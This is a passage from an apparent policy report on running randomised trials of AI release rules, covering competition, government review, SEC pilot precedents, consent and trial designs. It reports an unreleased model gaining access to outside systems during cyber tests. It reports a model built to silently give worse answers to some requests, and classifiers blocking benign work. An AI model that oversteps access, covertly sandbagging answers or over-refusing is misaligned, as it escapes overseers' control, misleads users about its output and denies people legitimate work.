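ARTEX also shows the limits of before-and-after comparisons. Its developer withdrew the code on 8 October, and an English translation appeared the same day. The Hacker News (2026) reports in *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* that researchers later found 8,427 exposed control panels, of which 7,596 had first appeared after the withdrawal. Fewer than 10 new panels a week had appeared in August, compared with 900 to 1,300 a week after the withdrawal. The withdrawal therefore did not stop the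 spread, and for *‘The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere’*, Cox (2026) spoke to several people who were still distributing the program in November. But the increase doesn't show that the withdrawal made the problem worse. The attacks in South Korea had just made ARTEX famous, so its use might have grown even faster if the original had stayed available. The count also includes security researchers' own copies and may include a panel twice if it moved.

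To separate the effect of release rules from the other causes, investigators would need to record which model each attacker used, how the attacker reached it and what safeguards were in force. Even a rough breakdown would limit how many attacks could be attributed directly to a rule change. Suppose attacks rise from 100 to 500 a month, and a representative sample shows that one company's service was used in 10 per cent of the 500. A change in that company's rules could then have directly caused at most 50 of the 400 additional attacks. It could have contributed to more if attackers had used the service earlier to write software that now runs on open models.

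For the attacks that involved its service, the company could replay the requests through its old and new safeguards. If both let a request through, loosening the rule probably made no difference to that request. Records may not survive long enough for this. Anthropic, for example, introduced 30-day record-keeping for its strongest models in June, and many victims take longer than that to discover a breach. Resold access also complicates attribution, because what looks to the company like one customer may be hundreds, all under the same version of the rule.

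The best evidence would come from an attack traced to an account in a randomised trial, because the company would know which rule had applied and that it had been assigned at random. Such cases would accumulate slowly. If one in ten of Japan's 830 reports had involved a given company's model, and investigators could trace a third of those to an account, the company would have about 28 cases. That is well short of the 70 that a conventional test requires but, if the cases were separate attacks, more than the 20 that raised the probability from 50 to 83 per cent in the earlier example.

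## Whether competing developers could take part

A release rule can be tested only if it stays in place until the results arrive. Fishery agencies can often arrange this because they set the quota for every boat. AI developers mostly set their own rules, as OpenAI's chief global affairs officer acknowledges in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). A developer with a stricter rule than its rivals may lose customers to them, just as a crew that voluntarily catches less fish leaves more for other boats.

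The size of this loss depends on how much of the business the trial covers. In the earlier trial, with 470,000 accounts in each arm, a developer with 500 million users would lose 47,000 of them, or about one in 10,000, if a tenth of the people under the strict rule left. It could withstand that loss without any help from its rivals. But a waiting period keeps the whole model from every customer while a competitor may be selling a better one.

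### The free-rider problem

Developers may also hold back from running trials because they can use the results of somebody else's. Suppose two developers, A and B, could each test a different safeguard. Running a trial puts a burden of 3 units on the developer that runs it, in staff time, lost customers and blame for any harm. Each result is worth 2 units to each developer, whoever ran the trial.

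| | B runs its trial | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| **A runs its trial** | A gains 1, B gains 1 | A loses 1, B gains 2 |
| **A does not** | A gains 2, B loses 1 | Both get 0 |

A is better off by 1 if it doesn't run its trial, whatever B does. The same is true for B, so neither runs one, although both would gain if both did. If a trial cost only 1, each developer would run its own whatever the other did. Even then, if both trials would answer the same question, each developer would prefer the other to go first, and both might wait.

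The problem grows as an industry divides into more companies. In the earlier lake example, a manager with ten lakes recovered the losses from a one-lake trial within a year, but a manager with only one lake took five years. Ten managers with one lake each would still gain from the trial as a group, but whichever of them bore the losses would have to wait five years to recover them, far longer than a frontier model stays in use.

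A developer can avoid free riders by keeping its results secret. Its rivals then have to do without the knowledge or repeat the trial and expose the public to the same risk again.

Bolton and Harris (1999) analysed the general problem in *Strategic Experimentation*. In their model, several players divide their time between a safe action with a known return and a risky one whose average return is unknown. Players experiment less than would be best for the group because each sees everyone's results and can learn from the others' experiments. But there is also an opposing "encouragement effect". A good result leads the other players to experiment more later, and the first player learns from those experiments too. This gives a player a reason to try the risky action even at odds that would deter someone working alone.

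Encouragement depends on rivals seeing the results, so a developer that hides its findings loses that benefit. The model also leaves out competition for customers. If customers who dislike A's strict rule move to B, B gains from A's trial before learning anything from it, and has even less reason to run its own trial.

*Experimentation in Federal Systems* (Callander and Harstad, 2015) models district governments that have different preferences and choose both whether to experiment and which policy to try. A result is most useful to districts with similar policies, so the group would do best if the districts tried similar things. Left to themselves, the districts choose dissimilar policies, each picking one that suits its neighbours badly so that they cannot simply wait and copy it.

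AI developers already use different safeguards, categories of harm and measures of success. These differences have ordinary technical reasons, so they are not evidence of a strategy, but they still make one company's results hard for another to apply, as in the model.

Callander and Harstad's remedy is for the central government to impose a common policy only after the districts have experimented. This gives each district a reason to try a policy that others could accept, because its policy may become the common one. Lehane proposes a similar sequence for American AI law, called "reverse federalism", in which states converge on common safeguards and Congress later adopts them. However, states that copy one another from the start will not discover which safeguards work best.

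### Pressure from rivals and open models

Some developers' policies allow them to relax a safeguard because of what a competitor has done. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lets the company lower its requirements in an area of dangerous capability if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a model with such capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must also judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and remain more protective than the other developer. An earlier version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from October 2024, contained a similar clause. If Anthropic lowered its safeguards for this reason, it said it would acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate.

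The last of OpenAI's conditions limits a race to the bottom. If two developers followed it, they could not keep undercutting each other, because each would have to stay stricter than the other. But one careless developer could still lower the standard for everyone else. If its safeguards scored 40 on some scale and OpenAI's scored 90, OpenAI could drop to 41 and still meet the condition.

A rival's release could end a trial early. Even if the developer kept both versions of the rule in place, attackers blocked by the strict one could use the rival's model instead, so the trial would measure something different after the release than before it.

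OpenAI's condition about overall risk also depends on the claim that attackers would get the same help elsewhere. That claim needs evidence, which a developer can't easily get from its own records. If it loosened a safeguard and saw more misuse, the extra attackers might be new or might have moved back from the rival's service.

Open models add to the pressure because their developers cannot enforce a strict rule after publishing the weights. The Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3 on 17 July 2026, 38 days after Anthropic launched Fable 5. CNBC reported that Kimi K3 had largely caught up with Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 and had beaten them on at least one independent benchmark. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, called this "concerning" and warned that other countries would not follow American rules.

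A benchmark score is an imperfect guide to what a model can do for an attacker. The best open models are generally some months behind, and Lehane argues that most of them compete on cost, control and speed of response rather than ability. The length of this gap still limits how long some trials can usefully run. If a developer withholds an ability for six months but an open model offers it after three, the developer will learn little about the effect of withholding it.

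### Evidence of restraint

Developers have accepted burdensome rules despite competition. In August 2026 OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success, after an unreleased model gained access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring would need about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it covered. Staff would halt the work if they could not confirm within 30 minutes that an alert was false. The company was also preparing a new version of its Preparedness Framework.

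The following month, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026). OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its stricter requirements were slowing releases.

So a leading developer will give up time and sales when it thinks a model is unsafe. This is weaker evidence that it would do so to learn something. In both cases OpenAI was reacting to bad results, which it could cite to explain the delay to customers and investors. A developer running a trial would have to impose a stricter rule on some customers while admitting that the rule might be unnecessary. Shelving the release also did not keep OpenAI out of the market for long, because it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

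Some signs suggest that companies will work together on measurement. Anthropic and its partners drafted a scale for rating safeguard bypasses that would let different developers describe the same problem in the same terms. Lehane says OpenAI will work with other frontier developers on voluntary standards, "with or without government support", starting with how they monitor their models. Common monitoring would make trials at different companies easier to compare. OpenAI also wants shared standards for when development should slow or stop, which would reduce the commercial penalty for the company that slows first.

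### Could a government act as the single manager?

A government could solve much of the free-rider problem by applying a trial to every developer and giving all of them the results. The US government has already taken on part of this role. Anthropic and OpenAI used to choose the early users of their strongest models. In July, CNBC reported that officials had begun to decide which companies got access, citing two people familiar with the matter (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). One person said that future releases to selected partners would need explicit government approval of each partner. Another source linked the change to Gold Eagle, a new programme in which the government and companies find and repair software flaws together.

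A White House official denied that the administration approves releases, and told CNBC that decisions about their timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies". Court papers have since supported CNBC's account of who clears partners. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes a government index of documents in a freedom-of-information case. The index lists 28 messages, sent between 25 June and 17 September, that told AI developers which trusted partners could use a model before its release. It does not show whether a developer could have ignored them.

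The government drew up these lists from confidential customer lists it had received for national security purposes. It can therefore see early users across several companies, which no single developer can. It could compare how quickly partners repaired their software with how quickly similar organisations without access did. But it would have to account for how officials had picked the partners, unless it chose some of them by lottery.

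As a manager, the government is still in a weaker position than a fishery agency. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that the government's review framework covers only closed models, meaning those whose weights the developer keeps private, that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks. The framework clearly defines neither of the last two conditions. Officials from various parts of the administration conduct the review, and no single office is in charge.

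Developers also have to trust whoever assigns the rules. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* warns that a president could hold back one company's model while letting a competitor release one. The think tank accepts that the June export controls on Anthropic's models may have been legitimate. But the Defense Department has been in a legal fight with the company since February, so Anthropic would have reason to be suspicious if officials gave it the strictest version of a rule. A public lottery would help, because every developer could see that its rule had been assigned by chance.

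### Why outsiders cannot learn from an unpublished rule

The administration finished its framework around 1 August and showed it to selected companies a few days later, but has not published it. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued on 1 September for the text, the names of the trusted partners and the legal basis. On 30 October the government withheld all 30 records it had found, including the seven-page framework. It argued that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security" and that the partner lists contained confidential commercial information.

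More than two dozen groups from the left and right signed a letter asking President Trump to publish the framework. They argued that secrecy puts smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage and may entrench the largest companies (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). Gold (2026) reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that the administration had generally left those developers out of its discussions.

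The complaint is plausible, but it applies to some developers more than others. The framework excludes open models, and many companies with less advanced systems will probably fall outside it too, so they avoid the delay and security requirements that larger rivals face. Secrecy does more harm to a company whose next closed model might qualify, because the company can't plan for a test it has never seen. It also hurts security firms that want early access but don't know how to qualify for it.

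Secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding out whether the rule works. Suppose one model reaches the public after a 10-day review and another after a 30-day review, and fewer attacks follow the second release. The longer review may have given defenders time to repair more flaws. But the second model may have been less capable, or officials may have required stricter safeguards for it. To choose between these explanations, an analyst has to know what the rule required, when it took effect and why the two reviews differed in length. If officials changed the rule between the releases without telling anyone, the analyst would wrongly assume that the same rule applied to both.

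Officials with access to the records could still learn from them. But outsiders, including other governments and developers, could not check the officials' conclusions or tell whether they had settled on a prediction before seeing the outcome.

Some secrecy is reasonable. If developers knew the exact questions in the government's cyber capability test, they could train their models to do well or badly on it, and attackers could learn which abilities worried officials most. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, accepts that there may be good reasons to classify the test, but he told The Daily Signal that there is "no good reason to hide how the program works" (*Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*, 2026).

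The government could follow that distinction by publishing the rule, the dates it changed, the number and type of partners, and what officials expected the rule to achieve, while keeping the test questions and the partners' names secret. If a prediction was itself sensitive, officials could give a dated copy to a congressional committee and publish it later.

### Shared trials and antitrust law

Developers could reduce the free-rider problem themselves by agreeing on a shared protocol. Each would run the same trial on a small part of its own service, with the same definitions and measurement period. Four equally large developers could divide the trial of 470,000 accounts per arm, so each would need only 117,500 per arm. Because every developer would have both arms, analysts could compare the rules within each company and then check whether the difference was similar across all four.

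An agreement also has to address the temptation to drop out. In the earlier table, each developer gains 1 by letting the other run the trial. If both had to pay 1.5 into a fund and got it back only by completing their own trials, running a trial would be better by 0.5 whatever the other developer did. The fund works only if nobody can refuse to pay. Members could instead share results only with developers that took part, but that would deny useful safety information to companies too small to run a trial.

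A third party could hold the pooled data so competitors would not see one another's customers. It could also track attackers who move between services, which no developer can do from its own records. It would need a way to match accounts without exposing ordinary users, and it would miss anyone who switched to an open model on a private computer. The outside auditors that six companies agreed to hire under September's White House accord might be able to do this. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes the accord as a continuation of self-regulation, so the companies would have to consent.

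Every developer could accept the same waiting period before release. Closed models would then reach the market in the same order as before, although all of them would lose time relative to open models. But if every model waited 30 days, nobody would learn what a shorter wait would achieve. A lottery could assign each developer a wait of 15 or 45 days for its next model and the other length for the one after. Each developer would wait 60 days in total, and analysts could compare the two lengths. With only a few major releases a year, the comparison could detect only large effects, if any.

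These arrangements may break competition law if companies agree to delay their products or restrict what customers can do. The US Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and good intentions are not a sufficient defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court held that they could not justify the ban by claiming that competition itself was dangerous. Developers that agreed among themselves to postpone their models could face a similar objection.

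Sharing methods and past results through a third party is probably less risky, especially if the data leave out prices and future plans and any developer can join. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act also gives joint research some protection. Courts must weigh a project's benefits against its harm to competition, and companies that register the project with the government face lower damages if they lose. But the act excludes most agreements that restrict how members market their products, so it would help little with a joint delay. Developers could ask the Justice Department for its view before they began. Informal encouragement from officials would not make an unlawful agreement lawful, but if Congress required the delay, competitors would not need an agreement.

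## Legal authority to vary rules and the consent of those affected

A developer can usually vary the release rules on its own service, because its contracts let it change what it sells. A government agency has only the powers the law gives it, so it needs a legal basis for applying different rules to similar companies as an experiment. The most useful American precedents come from the stock market. Regulators there completed one large experiment and changed their rules because of it, but a court stopped a later one before it began.

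Whether an agency has the power to run a particular test is a harder legal question than whether it may treat people unequally. American courts generally let economic rules treat similar people or businesses differently if the government has a rational reason, and a wish to learn can be one. In *Aguayo v. Richardson* (1973), a federal appeals court let New York test new work requirements for welfare recipients in only some districts, rejecting an equal protection challenge.

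### The short-sale pilot

A short seller borrows shares, sells them and hopes to buy them back at a lower price. From 1938, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, allowed short sales on exchanges only at a price above the most recent different price. Supporters of this rule feared bear raids, in which traders sell short to push a price down and frighten other investors into selling. The SEC proposed suspending the rule in 1976, but the New York Stock Exchange and others objected, and the agency eventually dropped the idea.

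In 2004 the SEC approved an experiment called the Regulation SHO pilot. Its staff sorted the stocks in the Russell 3000, a broad US index, by exchange and trading volume, and chose every third one. From May 2005, traders could sell those stocks short at any price, while the old restrictions still covered the rest. The SEC had said it might then abolish the restrictions for some or all stocks, replace them with a uniform rule, or keep them.

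SEC staff economists compared the two groups over the first six months in *Economic Analysis of the Short Sale Price Restrictions* (2007). Short sales made up a larger share of trading in the freed stocks, but daily volatility was no different. The economists reasoned that if the restrictions had been preventing bear raids, the freed stocks should have had more sudden falls that soon reversed, without a matching increase in sudden rises that reversed. Over five-minute periods the freed stocks had more reversals of both kinds, and over half-hour periods there was no clear difference. This suggests slightly jumpier prices rather than manipulation, although price data cannot prove what traders intended.

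Outsiders could check the work because the exchanges published short-sale data at the SEC's request. Diether, Lee and Werner (2009), in *It’s SHO Time! Short-Sale Price-Tests and Market Quality*, concluded that the SEC could safely suspend the restrictions permanently. According to a speech published by the SEC (2006), nine of the 12 outside experts at a public meeting also supported removing them, and the other three gave no direct opinion. The agency abolished the restrictions for all stocks in July 2007.

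The pilot does well on the four-question test. It had rival hypotheses, deliberate variation, a control group and a list of possible decisions, although the SEC had not said which results would justify each decision.

The SEC's *Regulation SHO and Rule 10a-1* (2007), which announced the repeal, discusses two weaknesses that a trial of AI release rules could share. The New York Stock Exchange supported repeal but noted that the market had not fallen unusually fast during the pilot, so the pilot had not shown what unrestricted short selling would do in a crash. Others worried that manipulators had been on "good behavior" because they knew the SEC was watching. Attackers who knew about a release experiment might also wait until it ended.

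The pilot had not covered a market crash, but one came with the financial crisis of 2008. Leading members of Congress and several exchanges then called for some form of the old rule, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Uptick Rule* describes, even though several studies had cast doubt on the claim that repeal had done harm. In February 2010 the SEC adopted a limited version, with two commissioners dissenting. Under this version, after a stock falls 10 per cent in a day, traders may sell it short only above the best current bid, according to WilmerHale's *The Return of a Short Sale Price Test*. The pilot's results came from calm markets and so could not settle an argument about a crash, but the reversal does not prove them wrong.

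The pilot may also have missed an effect that depended on freeing every stock. *Unshackling Short Sellers* reports that when full repeal took effect, short selling on the New York Stock Exchange rose markedly even in the stocks that were already free. One likely reason is that some traders sell many stocks short at once, which was difficult while restrictions still covered two-thirds of stocks. Walters and Hilborn had made the same objection to testing salmon recovery at a single site on the Fraser River.

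### The pilot that a court stopped

The SEC's next disputed experiment concerned trading fees. Many exchanges charge one side of a trade a fee and use it to pay a rebate to the broker on the other side. Critics say brokers may therefore send customers' orders to the exchange with the best rebate instead of the one with the best price. Defenders say rebates attract more offers and so improve prices for everyone.

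Since 2005 the SEC had capped the fee at 0.3 cents a share. In December 2018 it adopted a pilot that would cut the cap to 0.1 cents for 730 randomly selected stocks and ban rebates for another 730. The pilot would last one year, or two if the SEC extended it. Many of the 150 letters the SEC received about its original proposal came from companies that did not want their shares included.

The exchanges sued and won in June 2020. In *New York Stock Exchange LLC v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2020), the D.C. Circuit majority accepted that the SEC may make rules "necessary or appropriate" to carry out the securities laws, but held that this general power does not cover a costly rule whose only purpose is to collect data. An agency's rules should normally address a problem it has identified. The SEC had described a deep disagreement about rebates without taking a side, and it did not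 know whether it would regulate afterwards. It had also conceded that the pilot might raise investors' costs and impair competition.

The judges also objected that the pilot would have bound the exchanges but not the private trading venues that competed with them and handled about a third of all trading. Developers of closed AI models would have a similar complaint about a trial that restricted only their models, because customers could move to open ones.

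The court did not rule out experiments. It said the SEC's right to adopt experimental rules was not the issue, and the exchanges themselves accepted that the agency could run experiments that met its usual legal standards. In a concurring opinion reproduced by FindLaw, Judge Pillard agreed with the result but thought the case was closer than the majority suggested. The pilot followed almost ten years of study, and one trading firm had counted 17 other SEC pilots in progress.

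The decision allows an agency to experiment when it does not know which account is right, which is when an experiment is most informative. The SEC lost partly because it would not say which account was right, but according to Pillard it did not have to choose one, because "developing a testable hypothesis does not equate to prejudgment". It had to name a suspected problem within its powers, explain how the data could confirm or refute its hypothesis, and describe what it might do next. The four-question test requires much the same things, so an agency that designs its experiment well also improves its chances in court.

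For example, an AI regulator with general rule-making power would be in a weak legal position if it assigned waiting periods of 15 and 45 days just to see what happened. Its position would be stronger if it first said that early releases seemed to be leaving hospitals open to attack, predicted how many more flaws hospitals would repair in 45 days than in 15, and stated how large an improvement would lead it to propose the longer wait.

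Express authority from Congress would be safer still. The majority contrasted the fee pilot with the SEC's tick size pilot, which tested the minimum step between share prices. From October 2016 to September 2018, the stocks of about 1,200 smaller companies moved in steps of five cents instead of one. The gap between their buying and selling prices widened, and the one-cent step returned when the pilot ended.

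The majority said that Congress had ordered this pilot. Pillard disagreed, because a 2012 law had required the SEC only to study the question, which it did in a report that July. A bill suggesting a pilot later passed the House but never became law, so Pillard concluded that the SEC had acted under its general powers. If judges can disagree about the legal basis of a pilot that has already finished, an AI regulator should not rely on a vague instruction to study release rules.

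Relying on implied powers has also become riskier for agencies since 2024, when the Supreme Court ruled in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* that judges need not defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law. The current US review of frontier models rests on an executive order that creates no licensing requirement and so gives officials no clear power to assign release rules by lottery. If Congress creates an approval system, it could explicitly grant that power and limit the length of a trial and the risk it adds.

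### Sandboxes and model bills

The regulatory sandbox is the best-known legal tool for experiments with technology. The UK's financial regulator started the modern version in 2016, and more than 50 other countries have since copied it. Utah created sandboxes for finance, law and insurance, and then one open to any industry. The EU AI Act provides for sandboxes in which developers can test AI systems under a regulator's guidance. Developers that follow the agreed plan in good faith avoid fines under the Act, but they remain liable for damage to third parties.

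In *Experimenting with experimentation*, Brennen and Perault (2024) distinguish sandboxes, which mainly test products, from policy experiments, which test rules. A sandbox regulator usually asks whether one company's product can work safely without a certain requirement. To find out whether the requirement itself is worthwhile, the regulator would have to compare similar companies with and without it. Brennen and Perault found a proposal for "policy testing" sandboxes but no working example.

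Sandboxes also attract few companies in the United States. They work by relaxing existing rules, but developers still write most AI release rules themselves, so a regulator running a sandbox for frontier models would have few rules to waive.

Brennen and Perault propose four model bills for trials of technology policy. They argue that lawmakers hesitate to regulate because they cannot predict what a law will do and may be unable to repeal it if it goes wrong. A trial with an end date reduces both problems. Its results could also help a law survive a court challenge. A federal judge blocked California's online child safety law after finding that the state had too little evidence that the law's provisions would protect children.

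One bill would let social media companies share data about users removed for terrorist content, and another would let users choose how strictly a platform filters what they see. A third would test a certificate for age-checking systems. The fourth would shield participating generative AI companies from lawsuits over what their models write in response to users, unless the company was solely responsible, for example because its model had invented a defamatory claim. In return, the companies would share data with an audit committee that published yearly reports.

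Of the four, the AI bill comes closest to testing a rule, but it relies on volunteers and has no comparison group. Lawmakers could create one by holding a lottery among qualified applicants, as a sandbox regulator could. The bill's other weakness is that lawsuits can take longer than a short trial period, so the committee might see how companies reacted to the shield before it knew how courts would apply it.

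### Approval with experiments attached

An agency that decides whether a product may go on sale has more power to demand evidence. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) examine proposals to regulate frontier models the way the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medicines. They call this approval regulation. The regulator requires a company to test its product and uses the results to decide whether to allow the next step, such as release.

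Carpenter and Ezell think the approach is currently a poor fit for frontier AI. A drug is a fixed molecule, but developers and their customers keep modifying a model, so it is unclear when a modified version needs new approval. Drug regulators know from long experience which harms to look for, such as liver damage, and can estimate how often they occur, but AI regulators have no comparable list. Someone may also steal a model that its developer never released, whereas a failed drug can sit safely on a shelf.

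Carpenter and Ezell expect experience to remove some of these obstacles, as it did for medicines. In 1906 Congress let the federal government inspect drugs already on sale and remove them from the market. It required review before sale in the 1930s and proof of effectiveness in 1962. They suggest that lighter AI rules, such as registration and reporting, could teach regulators how to define and test models. They also warn that if all countries adopted the same rules too early, they would lose a chance to learn.

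Carpenter and Ezell have a broad idea of policy experimentation, in which any existing policy is partly an experiment. They doubt that experiments designed in advance would teach regulators enough on their own. Much of what they describe is closer to passive adaptive management, or to trial and error, than to active adaptive management. They concede that gradual learning has a serious limit, because the worst harms may be hard to recover from.

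But an approval system could support active experiments. A regulator that can refuse a release can also allow it on condition that the developer runs a randomised comparison afterwards. The FDA's experience shows that such conditions need enforcement. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, whose makers had agreed to 85 further studies. Five years later they had fulfilled only 26 of these commitments and submitted eight more for review. An AI regulator could make the looser rule expire on a fixed date unless the developer had delivered its results.

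### What users should know

A company that tests release rules on its own customers rarely needs an ethics board's approval, because US rules on human research mainly cover work that the federal government funds or conducts. The company therefore decides how much to tell its customers. Researchers often use blinding, which means hiding which version of a treatment each person receives, so that expectations do not affect the results. But customers may need to know which version they have.

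Anthropic faced this conflict in June 2026, although it was not running an experiment. It disclosed on page 13 of Fable 5's technical documentation that the model would give subtly worse answers to requests that seemed aimed at developing frontier language models. Users would not see when this happened. Understanding AI suggests that Anthropic was worried about rivals, especially in China, using Claude to build competing models.

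Secrecy made the safeguard harder to evade. Users can reword a blocked request until it works, but they may never notice that an answer is slightly worse. Honest users may not notice either. Suppose a university researcher tests the model on 1,000 questions, and the safeguard silently lowers its accuracy on 100 of them from 80 to 50 per cent. The researcher would measure 77 per cent overall instead of 80, and could publish the figure without knowing it was wrong.

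Critics objected that the safeguard would interfere with academic research and make it hard to trust any of Anthropic's models. The day after the launch, the company agreed that Fable 5 would now openly pass such requests to the weaker Opus 4.8.

A developer can avoid much of this conflict by hiding only some details of the trial. It can tell customers that it is testing different safeguards, what kinds of request they affect and when the trial will end, without revealing the exact thresholds or who has which version. It should also show users whenever a safeguard has changed an answer. Users who see many fallbacks may guess that they have the strict version, so the blinding will be imperfect. The developer can still hide the assignments from the staff who judge the outcomes, which prevents one source of bias without deceiving customers.

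Requiring consent makes misuse harder to measure. The developer could ask customers to join a trial before assigning them a version, so that refusals do not make the two groups differ. This would work well for studying whether engineers repair more software under a looser safeguard. But people planning an attack are unlikely to volunteer for closer monitoring, so a trial of volunteers would reveal little about them. To study misuse, the developer would probably have to include everyone and rely on general notice, while letting legitimate users leave the group with the stricter safeguard if it blocked essential work.

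### People who never agreed

The victims of misuse may have no relationship with the developer. If an attacker uses the less restricted version to shut down a hospital, the patients are harmed by an experiment they had never heard of. The developer cannot ask for their consent in advance because nobody knows who they will be. Brennen and Perault acknowledge that getting consent from everyone affected by a policy experiment may be impossible.

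Supporters of experiments reply that ordinary policy also lacks consent, since nobody asks the patients before a developer applies an untested rule to everyone. Brennen and Perault cite the Alliance for Useful Evidence, a British nonprofit, which argues that introducing an untested policy is itself an arbitrary experiment, and that governments do not learn from it whether they are doing harm.

How well this reply works depends on what people already know. Suppose that one of two safeguards would allow 10 serious attacks a year if it covered everyone, and the other would allow 30. The stricter one might be worse, because it also stops defenders from finding flaws. Suppose too that the number of attacks under each safeguard is proportional to the number of accounts it covers, and that a one-year trial with half the accounts under each shows which is safer. The table gives the expected number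 of attacks, using invented figures.

| Chance that the strict rule is safer | Strict rule for everyone, each year | Trial year | Each year after the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| 80% | 14 | 20 | 10 |

The reply is right if the odds are even. In that case, the trial exposes outsiders to no more expected harm than choosing either rule for everyone, and it halves the harm afterwards. It would be odd to object to the trial on ethical grounds but accept a guess about which rule to choose.

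If the strict rule is probably safer, the trial is expected to add six attacks in its first year and prevent four in each later year. Making up for the added attacks therefore takes 18 months after the trial ends, and the people it protects later may not be the ones it harmed. Decision tables for fisheries often favour experiments like this, which accept an expected loss now for knowledge that will be useful later. But strangers cannot agree to such a loss the way paying customers can.

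The comparison also depends on what the developer would otherwise have done. When Anthropic loosened its cybersecurity safeguards in September, it could have kept the old ones for a random half of eligible accounts for a few weeks. If the looser safeguards did increase the risk to outsiders, this would have increased it less than the actual release did. The main objection would have come from customers who had to wait, and Anthropic could have explained the delay and offered them a refund.

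A trial that loosens a rule only to learn needs a stronger justification. A public body that answers to the potential victims should approve it and limit the added risk, and the developer should pay for any damage. These conditions might be enough for a trial that modestly increases fraud, but they would not be enough for one that could plausibly help someone cause mass deaths, because no payment could repair the harm and no official could reasonably accept it on the victims' behalf.

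## Release experiments that could be run and those that could not

No AI developer appears to have published a trial that randomised a safeguard among its ordinary users. Companies and academics have randomised several other conditions of AI use, and their experience helps in planning trials of release rules.

### What researchers have already randomised

In the autumn of 2024, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a trial on chatbots and loneliness. They randomly assigned volunteers to one of three versions of ChatGPT (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) and one of three kinds of daily conversation (personal, non-personal or on any topic), which made nine groups. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants agreed to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They also answered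 regular questionnaires on loneliness, contact with other people and dependence on the chatbot. An ethics board approved the study. Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, 981 completed it, and each of them received $100.

Voice users were slightly less lonely than text users who spent the same time with ChatGPT, scoring about 0.03 to 0.04 points lower on a loneliness scale from 1 to 4. People who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended the month lonelier, but they had chosen how long to use it, so the researchers could not tell whether the use had made them lonelier. Every group used a chatbot, so the researchers also could not compare chatbot use with no use. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a three-week trial that avoided this problem by assigning some people to Replika, a companion chatbot, and others to word games.

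OpenAI gave its participants special accounts instead of experimenting on ordinary users, because it thinks users should know about experiments on their emotional well-being and opt in to them (*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, 2025).

OpenAI was slow to act on the results. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* that the study gave safety researchers the idea of reminding people in very long sessions to take a break. Some colleagues thought the study was too small and poorly designed. The company set the idea aside for months, until reports emerged of severe effects on some users. Staff would have had less to argue about if OpenAI had agreed beforehand which result would justify the reminders.

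A school experiment came closer to randomising a safeguard. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues compared about 1,000 high-school pupils who had a basic AI tutor, a tutor with guardrails or neither. On a later exam taken without help, pupils who had used the basic tutor did 17 per cent worse than those who had neither. The guardrails almost eliminated this harm. However, they protected the users themselves, while many release rules protect other people.

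### Five possible designs

The five designs below are ordered from least to most demanding. They are illustrations with invented numbers, and none comes from a developer or from the works discussed here.

| Design | Unit | Versions compared | Main outcome | Size | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Classifier threshold | Account | Strict or loose, for requests judged very likely harmless | Tasks abandoned | 120,000 accounts | 4 weeks |
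| 2. Order of trusted access | Vetted organisation | Access now or in 12 weeks | Serious flaws still open | 400 organisations | 12 weeks |
| 3. Login checks | Vetted organisation | Current or stricter checks | Organisations still active, and simulated thefts that succeed | 1,000 organisations | 8 weeks |
| 4. Waiting period | Minor model | 10 or 30 days | Flaws repaired before public release | 12 models | 10 months with three developers |
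| 5. Identity checks for new accounts | Country | Checks now or in a year | Accounts caught in fraud | 40 countries | 1 year |

### Two thresholds for harmless requests

A developer that blocks harmless requests may want to know how much work this interrupts. Like the security engineers in the earlier example, people may make do with the fallback model's answer, or many may give up.

To test this safely, the developer needs to loosen the safeguard without letting dangerous requests through. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories. The most dangerous is prohibited use, such as building ransomware. High-risk work, such as developing ways to exploit a flaw, is useful to both professionals and attackers, while low-risk work is usually defensive. The last is benign work, such as debugging, installing patches and reading logs. Anthropic does not intend its classifiers to block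 benign work, but they sometimes do.

A developer could use a second classifier to sort requests into these categories. In the loose arm, the developer would raise the blocking threshold from, say, 0.3 to 0.6 for requests the second classifier judged benign. It would treat all other requests the same in both arms.

The service would score requests in both arms, so analysts could find each account's first benign request with a score between 0.3 and 0.6. Comparing these first requests would be fair because accounts in both arms would have had the same experience until then. Later requests would be less comparable because a block may change what people ask next.

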